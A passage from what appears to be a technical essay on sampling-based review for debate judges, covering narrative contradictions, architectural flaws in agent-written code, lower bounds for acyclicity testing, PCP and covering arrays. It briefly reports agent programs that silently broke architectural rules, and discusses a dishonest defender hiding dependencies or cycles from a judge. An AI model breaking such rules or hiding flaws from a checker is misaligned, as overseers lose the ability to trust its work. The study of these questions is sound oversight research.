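A contradiction can also be deliberate. For example, a narrator claims in chapter 2 that he never met the victim, and a letter in chapter 20 shows that they were married. The discovery that he lied may be the point of the novel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish surprise endings and similar devices from errors.

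In one of the paper's own examples, a girl known throughout her school as extremely shy stands up in class and loudly praises herself. The paper presents this as an error of characterisation. But the story, which a language model wrote, mentions that her classmates were completely surprised, so it seems to mark the behaviour as out of character.

Even unintended contradictions differ in how much they matter. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, the location of Watson's war wound changes, which has little effect on the plot. In "Little Red Riding Hood", the wolf could have eaten the girl when they first met, and the rest of the plot depends on his not doing so. FlawedFictions treats both kinds as errors, so a count of contradictions is a poor measure of how badly a story is flawed.

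In a debate about a novel, a challenger could quote only the narrator's denial and the letter that contradicts it, and the defender could answer by quoting the narrator's later confession to lying. But if the author only hints at the lie, the judge may need to read much of the novel to decide whether the contradiction is a flaw.

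## Architectural flaws in codebases: using dependencies and change history to choose pairs

The files of a program have no natural order, so a reviewer can't choose pairs by distance, as they could in a story. Most source files have import statements, which name the other files they use. The version history also lists which files developers changed in each commit (a saved set of changes). A reviewer can use both records to decide which pairs of files are worth comparing.

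### Flaws that no single file shows

A program's architecture is how it is divided into parts and how those parts depend on one another. Three kinds of architectural flaw are hard or impossible to see in one file.

An *unstable interface* is a file that many others use and that keeps changing in ways that force them to change too. Suppose 80 files in an online shop's code use a file that defines a price. The file first stores the price as a number, then adds a currency, then a tax rate. Each version is reasonable, but each change breaks some of the 80 files.

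A *hidden dependency* connects two modules that must agree even though neither imports the other. One module might write dates to a database with the day first, while another reads them with the month first. *Beyond the 'Diff' (2026)*, a paper on how AI agents erode software designs, mentions delays in old code that look pointless but prevent rare timing errors. An agent tidying the file may remove such a delay because the reason for it is outside that file.

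A *violated layer* is a dependency in a forbidden direction. Many programs are built in layers, so that the screens may use the business rules, for example, but not the reverse. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) quotes such a rule from a real project, where code in "pgqueuer/core/" must not import from "pgqueuer/adapters/". Anyone who knows the rule can spot a violation in a single import statement. Without the rule, the two files may look fine even side by side, so the witness has to include it.

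### Finding the patterns in dependencies and history

*Hotspot Patterns* (Mo, Cai, Kazman and Xiao, 2015) defines several architectural flaws precisely enough for a program to detect them. The program needs a dependency graph, with an edge from each file to every file it uses, and the number of commits that changed each pair of files together.

Let D(f) be the set of files that depend on file f, and let c(f, g) be the number of commits that changed both f and g. In simplified form, f is an unstable interface if

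|D(f)| ≥ a and |{g ∈ D(f) : c(f, g) ≥ b}| ≥ h.

A file f qualifies if at least a files depend on it and at least h of those have each changed together with it at least b times. With a = 10, b = 3 and h = 5, the price file qualifies if at least five of its 80 dependents have each changed with it at least three times. The sampling unit here is a file with all its dependents, because no single pair shows the pattern.

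To find hidden dependencies, the program looks for files that often change together even though their modules are independent in the dependency graph. Developers who repeatedly edit the same two files together probably know of a connection that the imports don't show.

Mo and colleagues also look for cycles between packages, which are folders of related files. This catches many layering violations, because the upper layer already uses the lower one and an import in the opposite direction creates a cycle.

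They found that files involved in more of these patterns had more bugs and more changes. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a file that rarely changes can't be an unstable interface, and bug fixes are changes. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that the architecture caused the bugs.

Xiao, Cai, Kazman and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Quantifying Architectural Debt*, measured how much maintenance effort such groups of connected files take. They estimated effort from the code changed to fix bugs. In seven large open-source projects, the five groups that took the most effort contained 8% to 25% of the error-prone files and accounted for 20% to 61% of the maintenance effort. Because the researchers chose these groups for their high past effort, the same groups may take a smaller share in future. Still, a reviewer with little time would do well to start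 with them.

### How many pairs the imports leave

A project with 1,000 files has 499,500 pairs of files. If each file imports six others, the dependency graph has about 6,000 edges, 83 times fewer. Suppose, as for the random pairs of functions, that there is one flawed pair for every 100 files, and that all flawed pairs are on import edges. The share of edges that are flawed is then

cN ÷ 6N = c/6,

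where N is the number of files and c = 0.01. By the rule of three, a reviewer needs about 18/c = 1,800 random edges for a 95% chance of catching a flaw.

| | 1,000 files | 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of files | 499,500 | 49,995,000 |
| Import edges | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Random pairs to find a flawed pair | 150,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Random edges to find a flawed pair | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The number of edges grows in proportion to the number of files, so N cancels out and the sample size is the same for a project of any size, as it is for single units. At a minute per comparison, 1,800 edges take 30 hours and 150,000 pairs take 2,500 hours. A minute may be enough for an edge, because the reviewer can go straight to the lines where one file uses the other.

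The saving depends on how many of the flawed pairs are on import edges. If only half are, the reviewer needs to check about 3,600 edges to catch one, and checking more import edges will never reveal the other half.

Change history gives a different list of pairs. A project with 5,000 commits that each changed three files has at most 15,000 pairs that ever changed together, about 3% of all pairs in a project of 1,000 files. Requiring several joint changes shortens the list further. If the reviewer removes every pair connected by an import, the remaining pairs are candidates for hidden dependencies.

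### What each list leaves out

Two modules can depend on each other in ways that imports don't show, such as sharing a database table, reading the same setting or having to agree on a date format. Software that extracts dependencies from code can also miss some. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code. At that rate, a checker would report about 4,600 of 6,000 dependencies.

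Change history has the opposite problem of including many harmless pairs. A file and its tests are supposed to change together, and a commit that reformats 200 files creates 19,900 pairs that may have nothing else in common. Ghimire and Damian report that an earlier method for mining architectural violations from version history was about 54% to 63% precise on three systems. A reviewer can tolerate roughly four false alarms in ten, but can't assume that every pair on the list is a flaw.

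Choosing pairs by change history also favours dependencies that developers remember. The two files show up as a pair if developers change the date format in both modules every time. But if someone changes one module and forgets the other, the program has a bug and the history records no joint change.

New code has hardly any history to use. If an agent writes 1,000 files and saves them in one commit, all 499,500 pairs have changed together once, so the history can't distinguish between them. In a debate, a defender that wrote the code could also hide a dependency by always changing the two files in separate commits. A judge who relies on history should therefore also sample some pairs from outside the list, as OASIS does when it draws a few record pairs uniformly.

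### Agents in established Java projects

Coding agents now write a lot of new code, and studies of its architecture seem to disagree. In the most reassuring study, *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compared 74 open-source Java projects that adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects without detectable adoption, from six months before adoption to six months after.

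A program called Arcan counted four kinds of "architectural smell", or suspicious pattern, in the dependency graphs:

- cycles
- packages that depend on less stable packages
- hubs, which use many parts of the program and are used by many others
- oversized components

Relative to the comparison projects, the number of smells in the adopting projects rose by 1.1%, which could easily be chance, while the amount of code rose by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam attribute this fall entirely to the added code and warn against reading it as an improvement.

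The "no change" result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells may have grown almost as fast as the code. But they probably didn't grow as fast as the number of package pairs. The number of packages rose by 9.7%, so the number of pairs rose by about 20%, and a 20% rise in smells is well outside the interval.

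Cycles also make up most of the total, averaging 333 per snapshot of a project, compared with fewer than ten for each of the other kinds, so a large rise in one of the rarer kinds would barely change the total. Dependencies on less stable packages rose by 5.8%, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing four kinds.

### What "structural erosion" measures

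In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) found that agents' code deteriorates quickly. They had 15 agents write programs from scratch and then extend their own code in several steps, for 36 problems with 196 steps in total. "Structural erosion" increased in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 Python projects on GitHub.

Despite its name, this measure doesn't involve relations between files. It starts with the cyclomatic complexity CC of each function, which counts the independent paths through its code. Each function f has a mass

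mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%.

A reviewer could estimate erosion from a random sample of single functions, without comparing any two, so the finding is compatible with Larsen and Moghaddam's. Agents could be writing bloated functions while leaving the dependencies between modules mostly unchanged. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this because an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor found a 41% rise in code complexity. They call the explanation untested.

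Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the human projects. The comparison is rough because each agent step added a new feature, while the human steps were randomly sampled commits, which can be tiny or months apart.

### Why tests failed under architectural constraints

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, asked agents to build the same web service under increasingly strict requirements. At the lowest level, the agents could structure the code as they liked. Higher levels added a layered architecture, a particular database and a library for accessing it. For the eight combinations of model and agent software that did well without constraints, the share of test checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. Ghimire and Damian report the fall as 27 points,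 but the conference version of *Constraint Decay* also gives 30.

The agents mostly didn't break the architecture. A run that violated a structural requirement scored zero, but removing this penalty changed the average fall only from 30 points to 28. Violated constraints were the main cause of just 1% of the 194 failed runs of the model Qwen3-Coder-Next. Most failures were logic errors, often in database queries.

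The layered architecture alone lowered scores by 9.1 points, while PostgreSQL lowered them by 19.3. So the agents generally kept to the required structure, but the programs they wrote within it worked less well. The layer check examined only the direction of imports, so it could not detect hidden dependencies.

### Direct evidence of coupling and broken rules

The clearest conflict is with *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026), which studied both short programs and complete systems written by agents. It found that more capable models produced more bloated and more tightly coupled code, and that detailed prompting didn't prevent this. Coupling is a relation between parts, so this finding concerns architecture.

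The results may differ because an agent that adds a feature to a mature Java project can copy the existing structure, and in many projects a maintainer reviews the result, while an agent that builds a system from nothing has to choose the structure itself. Larsen and Moghaddam studied only mature projects and acknowledge that the effect may differ in new ones.

Zhu and colleagues also report that the volume of code almost perfectly predicts structural degradation. To the extent that degradation is a count of flaws, this is less alarming, because longer programs would have more flaws even at a constant rate per thousand lines.

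Ghimire and Damian tested whether coding agents break explicit dependency rules. They collected 184 such rules from files that developers write to instruct agents, and turned each into a check on import statements. Among 7,480 commits, 0.29% of those made with an agent's help broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of the others. There were only 14 violations in all, too few to establish a difference. If these are the true rates, a study would need roughly 21,000 commits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

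A larger problem was that 33 of the 184 rules (18%) were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. An agent that reads such a rule will also see code that breaks it.

The evidence gives little reason to think that agents quickly damage the dependency graph of an established project, but more reason for concern about systems they build from scratch. Hidden dependencies are largely unmeasured, because Arcan, the import checks and the complexity scores would all miss them.

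### Reviewing a very large port

There can be too much new code to review in full. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript runtime Bun, described how AI agents ported it in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The port involved 535,496 lines of code, or almost 49,000 a day.

If the engineer had done nothing but read for eight hours a day, at 500 lines an hour, they would have covered 44,000 lines, about 8% of the code. A random 8% of the files would include both members of less than 1% of the pairs. If we assume an average of 400 lines per file, there are about 1,340 files, which form almost 900,000 pairs. If each file has six imports, there are only about 8,000 import edges. Comparing the two files on every edge would take 134 hours at a minute per edge, while a random sample of 1,800 edges would take 30 hours.

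Eleven days of commits would provide little history for finding hidden dependencies. But if a port keeps the original program's division into files, a reviewer can use the original's change history to choose pairs. The reviewer can also compare the two programs' dependency graphs and look first at edges that exist only in the port's graph.

### When the design has no faulty pair

Some architectural flaws lie in the number of dependencies to and from a file rather than in any one pair of files. If 40 files use a hub and the hub uses 30 others, each dependency may be reasonable on its own, and removing any one of them would leave the hub in place. Like the cost of a plan, the number of dependencies is a sum, and a program can compute it for every file from the list of imports.

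Deciding whether a hub is harmful takes judgement. Tessa, Bochicchio and Arcelli Fontana (2025), in *Exploring Architectural Smells Detection Through LLMs*, gave a language model 135 cases, 100 of them hubs, from 39 Java projects. The model recognised all the hubs but also raised false alarms. A program that called every case a hub would also find all 100 and be correct 74% of the time. Only 49% of the model's explanations were rated satisfactory, so a judge in a debate could not rely on them.

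A design can also obey every rule and still be awkward. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a task manager whose services had to publish events to a shared "event bus" instead of calling each other directly. When someone commented on a task, the system had to notify the person responsible for the task. The comment service lacked that person's identity and wasn't allowed to call the task service to get it.

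In the best solutions, the router, which receives all outside requests, passed the necessary data along when it created the comment. Other programs intercepted events and republished them in a changed form, and some silently broke the rule. An import check can catch a forbidden call between services, but it can't detect a clumsy workaround that uses only permitted channels.

Canedo scored the programs with an import check and with a language model as judge. The correlation between the check's results and the judge's score for following the rules was only 0.21, and each found violations that the other missed. The low correlation doesn't show which was more accurate. The import check found no violations in many programs, which leaves little variation for the judge's scores to match.

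Other weaknesses become visible only when the program has to change. In one *SlopCodeBench* problem, an agent writes a tool for searching Python files and later has to support JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java. If every function assumes Python, the tool can work perfectly at first, with no two functions in conflict, but adding the next language means rewriting much of it. Whether this was a bad design depends on which changes were likely, and a reader can't learn that from the code alone.

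A reviewer could therefore sample changes instead of files, drawing requests at random from the project's list of planned features and counting the modules each one would affect. Each request's count doesn't depend on the other requests, so the additive model applies again. If 60 sampled requests would each affect only one module, this supports the claim that fewer than 5% of the requests on the list would affect several.

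Working out which modules a request affects is difficult, and a hidden dependency could make the count too low. The list of requests may also be a poor guide to what users will want later.

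## Dependency cycles: when sampling paths fails

In a cycle of imports, each file imports the next and the last imports the first. For example, file A might import B, B import C, C import D, and D import A. Nobody can then reuse or test one of the four without the others. Each import may be reasonable on its own, and removing any one of them fixes the problem, so the witness is all four files. A reviewer could try to find cycles by sampling paths, starting at a random file and following one import after another.

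This is a poor way to find any particular cycle. Suppose a project has 1,000 files with five imports each, and the reviewer follows four random imports in a row. To trace a given four-file cycle, the walk must start at one of its files and then pick the right import out of five, four times:

4/1,000 × (1/5)⁴ = 0.0000064.

Each walk has about a 6 in a million chance of finding the cycle, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 470,000 walks. Reading the imports of every file instead takes 1,000 readings. For a ten-file cycle and a ten-step walk, the chance per walk is about one in a billion.

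Anchored search works better than sampling paths. A reviewer draws a random file and reads every file within three imports of it. If each file imports at most five others, that is at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 files. The reviewer will find any four-file cycle that contains the starting file. If 4% of files are on such a cycle, about 75 starts give a 95% chance of finding one, whatever the size of the project. That means reading up to 11,700 files, which is pointless in a 1,000-file project but only about 1% of a million-file project.

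Short cycles are therefore easy to find in a very large project, as long as they are common. Long cycles are much harder to find because, with five imports per file, reading everything within eight steps of a single file could mean reading 488,281 files.

### What property testing promises

Property testing is the branch of computer science that studies how little of a large object an algorithm can inspect and still judge it. The algorithm, called a tester, has to distinguish objects that have some property from objects that are far from having it (Goldreich, 2010, *Introduction to Testing Graph Properties*). Here the object is a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way edges, and the property is acyclicity, the absence of cycles. The tester must accept an acyclic graph and reject one that is far from acyclic, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. For any other graph,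 either answer is allowed.

"Far" refers to the number of repairs. If a graph has n points with at most d outgoing edges each, it is ε-far from acyclic when breaking all its cycles requires deleting at least

ε × d × n

edges. For 1,000 files with five imports each and ε = 1%, that is 50 imports.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a project with a single cycle. Deleting one import breaks the cycle, so a tester is allowed to accept the project every time. The same is true of 100 cycles that all pass through one import. Chen, Randolph and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Lower Bound on Cycle-Finding in Sparse Digraphs* that finding a lone cycle takes a number of queries proportional to n, even if the cycle is short and the graph has no other edges.

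Goldreich defends this tolerance with the example of a design that someone may have to act on before there is time to check it fully. A tester rejects designs that would take a lot of work to fix, so any flawed design it accepts can be fixed later with little work. This makes sense for import cycles, since a developer can remove one bad import later. It is less reassuring for the sentences about Ana, Ben and Cleo, or for a schedule, where one cycle of time constraints makes the whole schedule impossible.

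Some testers have *one-sided error*, which means they never reject an acyclic graph. Such a tester can reject only after finding a cycle, which a judge could then check. A *two-sided* tester may also reject on statistical evidence, without finding a cycle.

### When most pairs are related

Sampling works well if a large share of all pairs have an edge between them. Suppose an expert can say which of any two essays is better, and we draw an edge from the better essay to the worse. If the judgements contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking can agree with all of them.

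For dense graphs like this one, *Testing Properties of Directed Graphs* (Bender and Ron, 2002) gives a tester that needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of essays. Each query checks one pair, and ε is now a fraction of all N² ordered pairs.

Joint reading is enough to achieve this. Suppose a graph is 10%-far from acyclic, and we repeatedly remove an essay that has edges to remaining essays numbering fewer than 10% of all essays, deleting those edges each time. If this process removed every essay, we would have deleted less than 10% of the pairs, and every surviving edge would lead from an essay removed later to one removed earlier. The remaining graph would then have no cycles, which contradicts the assumption that the original was 10%-far from acyclic. So the process must stop at a group in which every member has edges to other members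 numbering at least 10% of all essays.

If we draw 100 essays at random, the sample will almost certainly include members of this group. Each sampled member has at most a 0.9⁹⁹ chance, or about 1 in 34,000, of having no edge to another sampled member, so the chance that any of them lacks one is below 0.3%. Otherwise, we can keep following edges from one sampled member to another without reaching a dead end. Since the sample is finite, we eventually come back to an essay we have already visited, which completes a cycle. The expert needs to compare only 4,950 pairs, even if there are a million essays.

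For dense undirected graphs, no method can be much better than joint reading. Goldreich cites a theorem that if any tester works with q queries, another works by drawing a number of points proportional to q and checking every pair among them. This raises the number of queries to roughly q² at most. If the original tester has one-sided error, 2q points are enough.

This doesn't help with code, where few pairs of files have an import between them. In the project with 1,000 files, deleting all 5,000 imports would change 0.5% of the million ordered pairs, so by this measure every such project is almost acyclic. To detect that a tenth of the imports must be deleted to remove every cycle, ε would have to be 0.0005. Then 1/ε² is four million, more than the number of pairs.

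### Sparse graphs that can only be followed forwards

For sparse graphs, *Property Testing in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Goldreich and Ron, 2000) instead represents the graph as a list of neighbours for each point and measures distance as a share of the places in those lists. In the version that best matches reading code, a query names a file and returns the files it imports, but not the files that import it.

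Seeing a file's imports but not its importers can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether any file is imported by three others, in a project of n files where many are. If queries also returned the importers, a fixed number of queries would be enough. Without them, the reviewer has to sample three files that import the same one. Among q files there are about q³/6 triples, and each matches with probability of order 1/n², so q must be of order n^(2/3). *An Optimal Separation between Two Property Testing Models* (Peng and Wang, 2023) credits both results to Hellweg and Sohler. A searchable index of importers would remove this obstacle, but cycles might still be hard to find.

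Nobody knows an acyclicity tester that uses only forward queries and needs just o(n) of them, a number that becomes a vanishing share of n as the graph grows. Researchers have proved increasingly high lower bounds on the number of queries needed. The two latest claims are in Yoshida's *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model* (April 2026) and Czumaj, Peng and Wang's *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity* (November 2026).

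| Lower bound | Type of tester | Queries grow at least like | For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Ron | two-sided | n^(1/3) | 100 |
| Bender and Ron | one-sided | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | one-sided | n^(5/9) | 2,200 |
| Yoshida (disputed) | two-sided | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Yoshida (disputed) | one-sided | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Czumaj and colleagues | both | n^(1−η) for any η > 0 | 250,000 for η = 0.1 |

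The second row follows from the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. Bender and Ron split n points into two halves and draw random edges from each half to the other. Until an algorithm has made about √n queries, every answer is probably a point it hasn't seen before, so it probably hasn't found a cycle.

On this graph, a random walk also finds a cycle after about √n steps. A walk of t steps forms about t²/2 pairs of visits, and the two visits in any pair are to the same point with probability roughly 1/n. For a million points, the walk has a 95% chance of returning to a point it has already visited within about 2,450 steps, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle. The graph has so many cycles that the walk can complete any of them, rather than having to trace a particular one as in the calculation with four files.

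Chen and colleagues made random walks fail to find cycles by adding dead ends to the graph. The graph has n "blue" points, which contain all the cycles, and 2n "red" points in layers that lead only forwards. Each edge from a blue point has about an even chance of leading to a red one, and a walk that reaches a red point can't return to the blue ones. A random walk therefore stays among the blue points for 20 steps about once in a million attempts, but it would need about √n steps there to complete a cycle.

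### How to hide cycles from any algorithm

In that graph, every walk from a given red point takes the same number of steps to reach the end, while walks from a blue point vary in length. An algorithm can therefore use a few trial walks to tell the colours apart and stay among the blue points. Czumaj and colleagues estimate that it would find a cycle after about n^(3/4) queries, so this graph can't be used to prove a bound close to n.

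Their own construction hides the cyclic part, called the core, behind several acyclic regions that are hard to tell apart. In a small version with two such regions, every point has 128 outgoing edges:

- From a point in the core, 32 edges stay in the core, 32 lead to the first region and 64 to the second.
- From a point in the first region, 64 edges lead onwards within the region and 64 lead to the second.
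- From a point in the second region, all 128 lead onwards within it.

No edge leads back to the core. Whatever point the algorithm queries, it typically gets 128 unfamiliar names in random order, and to stay in the core it has to guess which 32 to follow. It could try to recognise the first region by walking to its end, but then it has to guess which 64 edges stay in that region, which is the same problem. It is easy to keep going only in the last region, which is so long that walking to its end takes many queries.

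When there are more regions and a much smaller share of edges stays inside each, an algorithm that makes fewer than n^(1−η) queries sees only small fragments of the core. These fragments look like branching trees because the core has no short cycles. Czumaj and colleagues build an acyclic graph with the same outer regions and a layered core, and prove that the answers to the algorithm's queries would look almost the same in both graphs. Even the statistics of repeated names match, so the bound also applies to two-sided testers.

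The proof shows that no tester can work for every value of ε if its number of queries grows like n^0.9, or any other power of n with a fixed exponent below 1. But the ε in the theorem depends on η, so a tester with o(n) queries could still exist for a fixed ε, such as 1%. Czumaj and colleagues leave this as their main open question.

The proof covers only extremely small values of ε. Even for η = 0.5, which gives a bound of only √n, the published formulas require 65 regions and a number of edges per point that has more than 10¹⁹ digits. A later step converts the graph into one with two edges per point, but it replaces each original point with at least that many new ones. The share of edges that someone would have to delete is smaller than one divided by the original number of edges per point. No codebase is large enough for this to matter. The theorem explains why nobody has found a general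 method with a good guarantee, but a reviewer can't use it to decide how many of a million files to read.

The bound in Chen and colleagues' paper is weaker but applies to more ordinary graphs, with 80 edges per point and up to one edge in 60 to delete.

### Why breadth-first search fails

Breadth-first search visits everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. Chen and colleagues suggested running a fixed number of these searches from random points, each covering at most a small share of the graph. Czumaj and colleagues prove that this approach can't work in general.

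Every point of a core connects to a tree that narrows to a single point, which leads to a second tree that widens to as many points as the core has. A search that starts in the core soon reaches this second tree and has to read all its ends before it can go deeper into the core. By then it has made a number of queries proportional to n.

Code can have the same shape. Every module of a program might import a logging helper, which imports a few utilities, which import thousands of library files that never import anything from the program. A breadth-first search would read the whole library before it got far into the program. A person would skip the library, and the proof doesn't apply to searches that can abandon a branch. It also doesn't apply when the number of searches grows with n, or when queries also return incoming edges.

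### The dispute over the April bounds

Czumaj and colleagues could not verify the proofs of Yoshida's two bounds in the table, and they explain why the one-sided proof fails. Yoshida also surrounds a cyclic blue part with acyclic red layers, but red edges jump ahead by a random number of layers, and paths along them soon reach a dead end. On average, a red point leads to at most (d + 1)eᵈ others, where d is the number of edges per point. For d = 4, that limit is about 273, however large the graph is.

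Depth-first search can exploit this because it follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last point with an unexplored edge, and tries that edge. If it starts at a blue point, every detour into the red part ends quickly, and the search returns to its blue path and extends it. After about √n queries, the path probably meets itself. According to Yoshida's proof, any algorithm with roughly n^(2/3) queries should almost always fail on this graph.

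The objection seems sound, but it concerns the proof, not whether the bounds are true. If the November theorem is correct, setting η to 1/3 gives n^(2/3) for both types of tester, so Yoshida's two bounds hold. Both papers are recent preprints. Czumaj and colleagues disclose that OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, helped to develop their proofs, but that the main ideas and the hard graphs were their own.

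Yoshida also claims that *tolerant* testers, which must accept nearly acyclic graphs as well as acyclic ones, need a number of queries proportional to n. The counterexample doesn't affect this third result. A judge would often want a tolerant test, because a defender is more likely to claim that a large project has few cycles than that it has none.

### Where random walks succeed

Sampling paths can sometimes be useful even when the witness to a flaw is long. A graph is *bipartite* if we can split its points into two groups so that every edge joins points from different groups. Suppose each edge joins two people testifying at a trial who contradict each other, so that exactly one of them is telling the truth. If Ana contradicts Ben, Ben contradicts Cleo, and Cleo contradicts Ana, we can't consistently label each of them a liar or a truth-teller. The flaw is a cycle with an odd number of edges,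 and such cycles can be very long.

Goldreich and Dana Ron found a tester for this that needs about √n queries, ignoring factors that depend on ε and log n. It starts many random walks at the same point and records where they go. If one walk reaches a vertex after an even number of steps and another reaches it after an odd number, the two walks together contain an odd cycle. The birthday paradox applies here too, because a thousand walks form about 500,000 pairs.

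In an undirected graph, a walk can always go back the way it came, so it can't get trapped in a region without cycles. Czumaj and colleagues report that finding a cycle takes only about √n queries in sparse undirected graphs that have enough of them. So the difficulty with imports comes more from their direction than from the length of the cycle.

### When a program can read every link

These limits matter little for ordinary imports, because a program can extract every import and build the complete dependency graph. To look for cycles, it repeatedly removes any file that imports none of the remaining files. If it can't remove them all, every file left imports another file that is left, so there must be a cycle among them; otherwise there is no cycle. This check is equally reliable whether there is one cycle or a hundred. The program handles each file and each import once, so 1,000 files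 with five imports each take 6,000 steps, which run in a tiny fraction of a second.

The limits matter when someone has to judge each link. Suppose a long argument has 1,000 sub-claims, and an expert needs half an hour per sub-claim to work out which others it relies on. Checking the whole argument for circular reasoning would take 500 hours.

The defender can make circularity much easier to detect by numbering the sub-claims so that each relies only on those with lower numbers. A sound argument always has such a numbering. In a circular argument, any numbering leaves at least one sub-claim relying on another whose number isn't lower, because the numbers can't keep falling all the way round a cycle. A checker can therefore find the flaw in a single pair of linked sub-claims, without seeing the whole cycle.

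Numbering the claims in an argument makes random sampling effective. Suppose the argument is 1%-far from acyclic, meaning that at least 1% of its links must be deleted to break every cycle. Deleting all the links that go the wrong way under a numbering would break every cycle, so at least 1% of the links must go the wrong way under any numbering. A random sample of 299 links then has a 95% chance of including one, however long the argument is. But the judge has to draw from a complete list of links, because a defender can hide a cycle by leaving a link off. Even with a complete list, a sample of 299 would probably miss a single wrong link among 5,000.

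### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem goes further, and makes even a single unavoidable error easy to find by sampling. The theorem dates from the early 1990s, and Irit Dinur's *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (2007) gives a simpler proof.

Suppose a defender claims that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The natural proof is a colouring, which a judge can check one border at a time. If the claim is false, every colouring has at least one border where the colours match, but there may be only one among a million. The judge would have to check 950,000 borders for a 95% chance of finding it.

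Dinur's method turns the map into a larger set of checks, each of which still involves only two entries in the proof. If the claim is true, some proof passes them all. If it is false, every possible proof fails at least a fixed share of them, regardless of the map's size. The method works in rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Add connections to the graph so that random walks spread quickly over all of it.
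2. Have the defender write, for each country, the colours of every country within a certain number of steps. A new check follows a random walk and compares the entries at its two ends. They must agree wherever they overlap, and the colours along the walk must obey the rules. Many walks cross any one bad border, so many checks fail.
3. Encode the entries, which are now long, so that each check again reads only a small amount.

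The third step loses some of what the second gained, but each round still at least doubles the share of failing checks, until that share reaches a fixed level. Random walks are useful here because the first step has removed the dead ends and bottlenecks that trap them elsewhere. If a dishonest defender gave the same country different colours in different entries, those entries would be inconsistent.

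Raising the failure rate from one in a million to 1% takes about 14 doublings, after which 299 random checks are enough. But each doubling multiplies the length of the proof by a constant. If that constant were only ten, 14 doublings would make the proof 10¹⁴ times as long. In theory the growth can be far smaller. Dinur combined her method with earlier work by Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan to obtain proofs whose length is the original length times a power of its logarithm.

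The defender has to write this longer proof, and the judge reads only a few symbols of it. But those symbols mean little to a human reader, and a failed check shows that something is wrong without pointing to a bad border on the original map. The method also requires a claim that consists of exact rules a program can check, such as "no two neighbours have the same colour". A longer proof wouldn't provide such rules for deciding whether one sub-claim really supports another or whether a narrator is lying on purpose.

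## Interaction faults in running programs: testing many pairs at once

A reviewer reading code has to think of comparing the function that returns Celsius with the one that expects Fahrenheit. A run of the program that uses both functions brings them together automatically, along with every other pair of functions it uses. A run that calls 100 functions can therefore exercise up to 4,950 pairs, and the tester can sample runs instead of choosing pairs.

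Testers have developed this idea furthest for a program's settings. In an example from NASA (2012), a program fails when the altitude adjustment is 0 metres and the flow is below 2.2 litres per minute. Each value is harmless on its own, so the flaw is a relation between two settings. The faulty code can still be in one place, inside a branch that runs only when both conditions hold.

### Ten settings in six runs

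Suppose a program has ten settings, A to J, and each can be on or off. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. The settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 180 combinations. Every run gives a value to all ten settings, so it covers 45 of the 180. At least four runs are therefore necessary to cover them all, and six are enough:

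| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| Run 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| Run 3 | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| Run 4 | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| Run 5 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
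| Run 6 | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | on |

For example, run 1 has both A and J off, run 2 has only A on, run 4 has both on, and run 5 has only J on. A table like this is called a *covering array*. It has strength t if, for any t columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. The table above has strength 2.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to construct a set of six runs that tests every pair of on/off settings in all four combinations. Every setting is off in the first run. Each setting is then on in three of the other five runs, and no two settings have the same three. Any two settings are on together at least once, because two sets of three runs can't fit into five without overlapping. Each is also on without the other at least once, because their sets of runs differ. There are ten ways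 to choose three runs out of five, so six runs are enough for ten settings but not for eleven.

Random configurations also work well. Each run has a one in four chance of containing the combination that triggers a given two-setting fault, so 11 random runs have about a 96% chance of triggering it, however many settings there are. Every run includes all the settings, whereas a small random sample of functions would probably miss a single flawed pair because it leaves most functions out.

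### Why the number of runs grows so slowly

Covering every combination takes more runs than triggering one fault, but not many more. With k settings and r random runs, the average number of combinations that never appear is

4 × k(k − 1)/2 × (3/4)ʳ.

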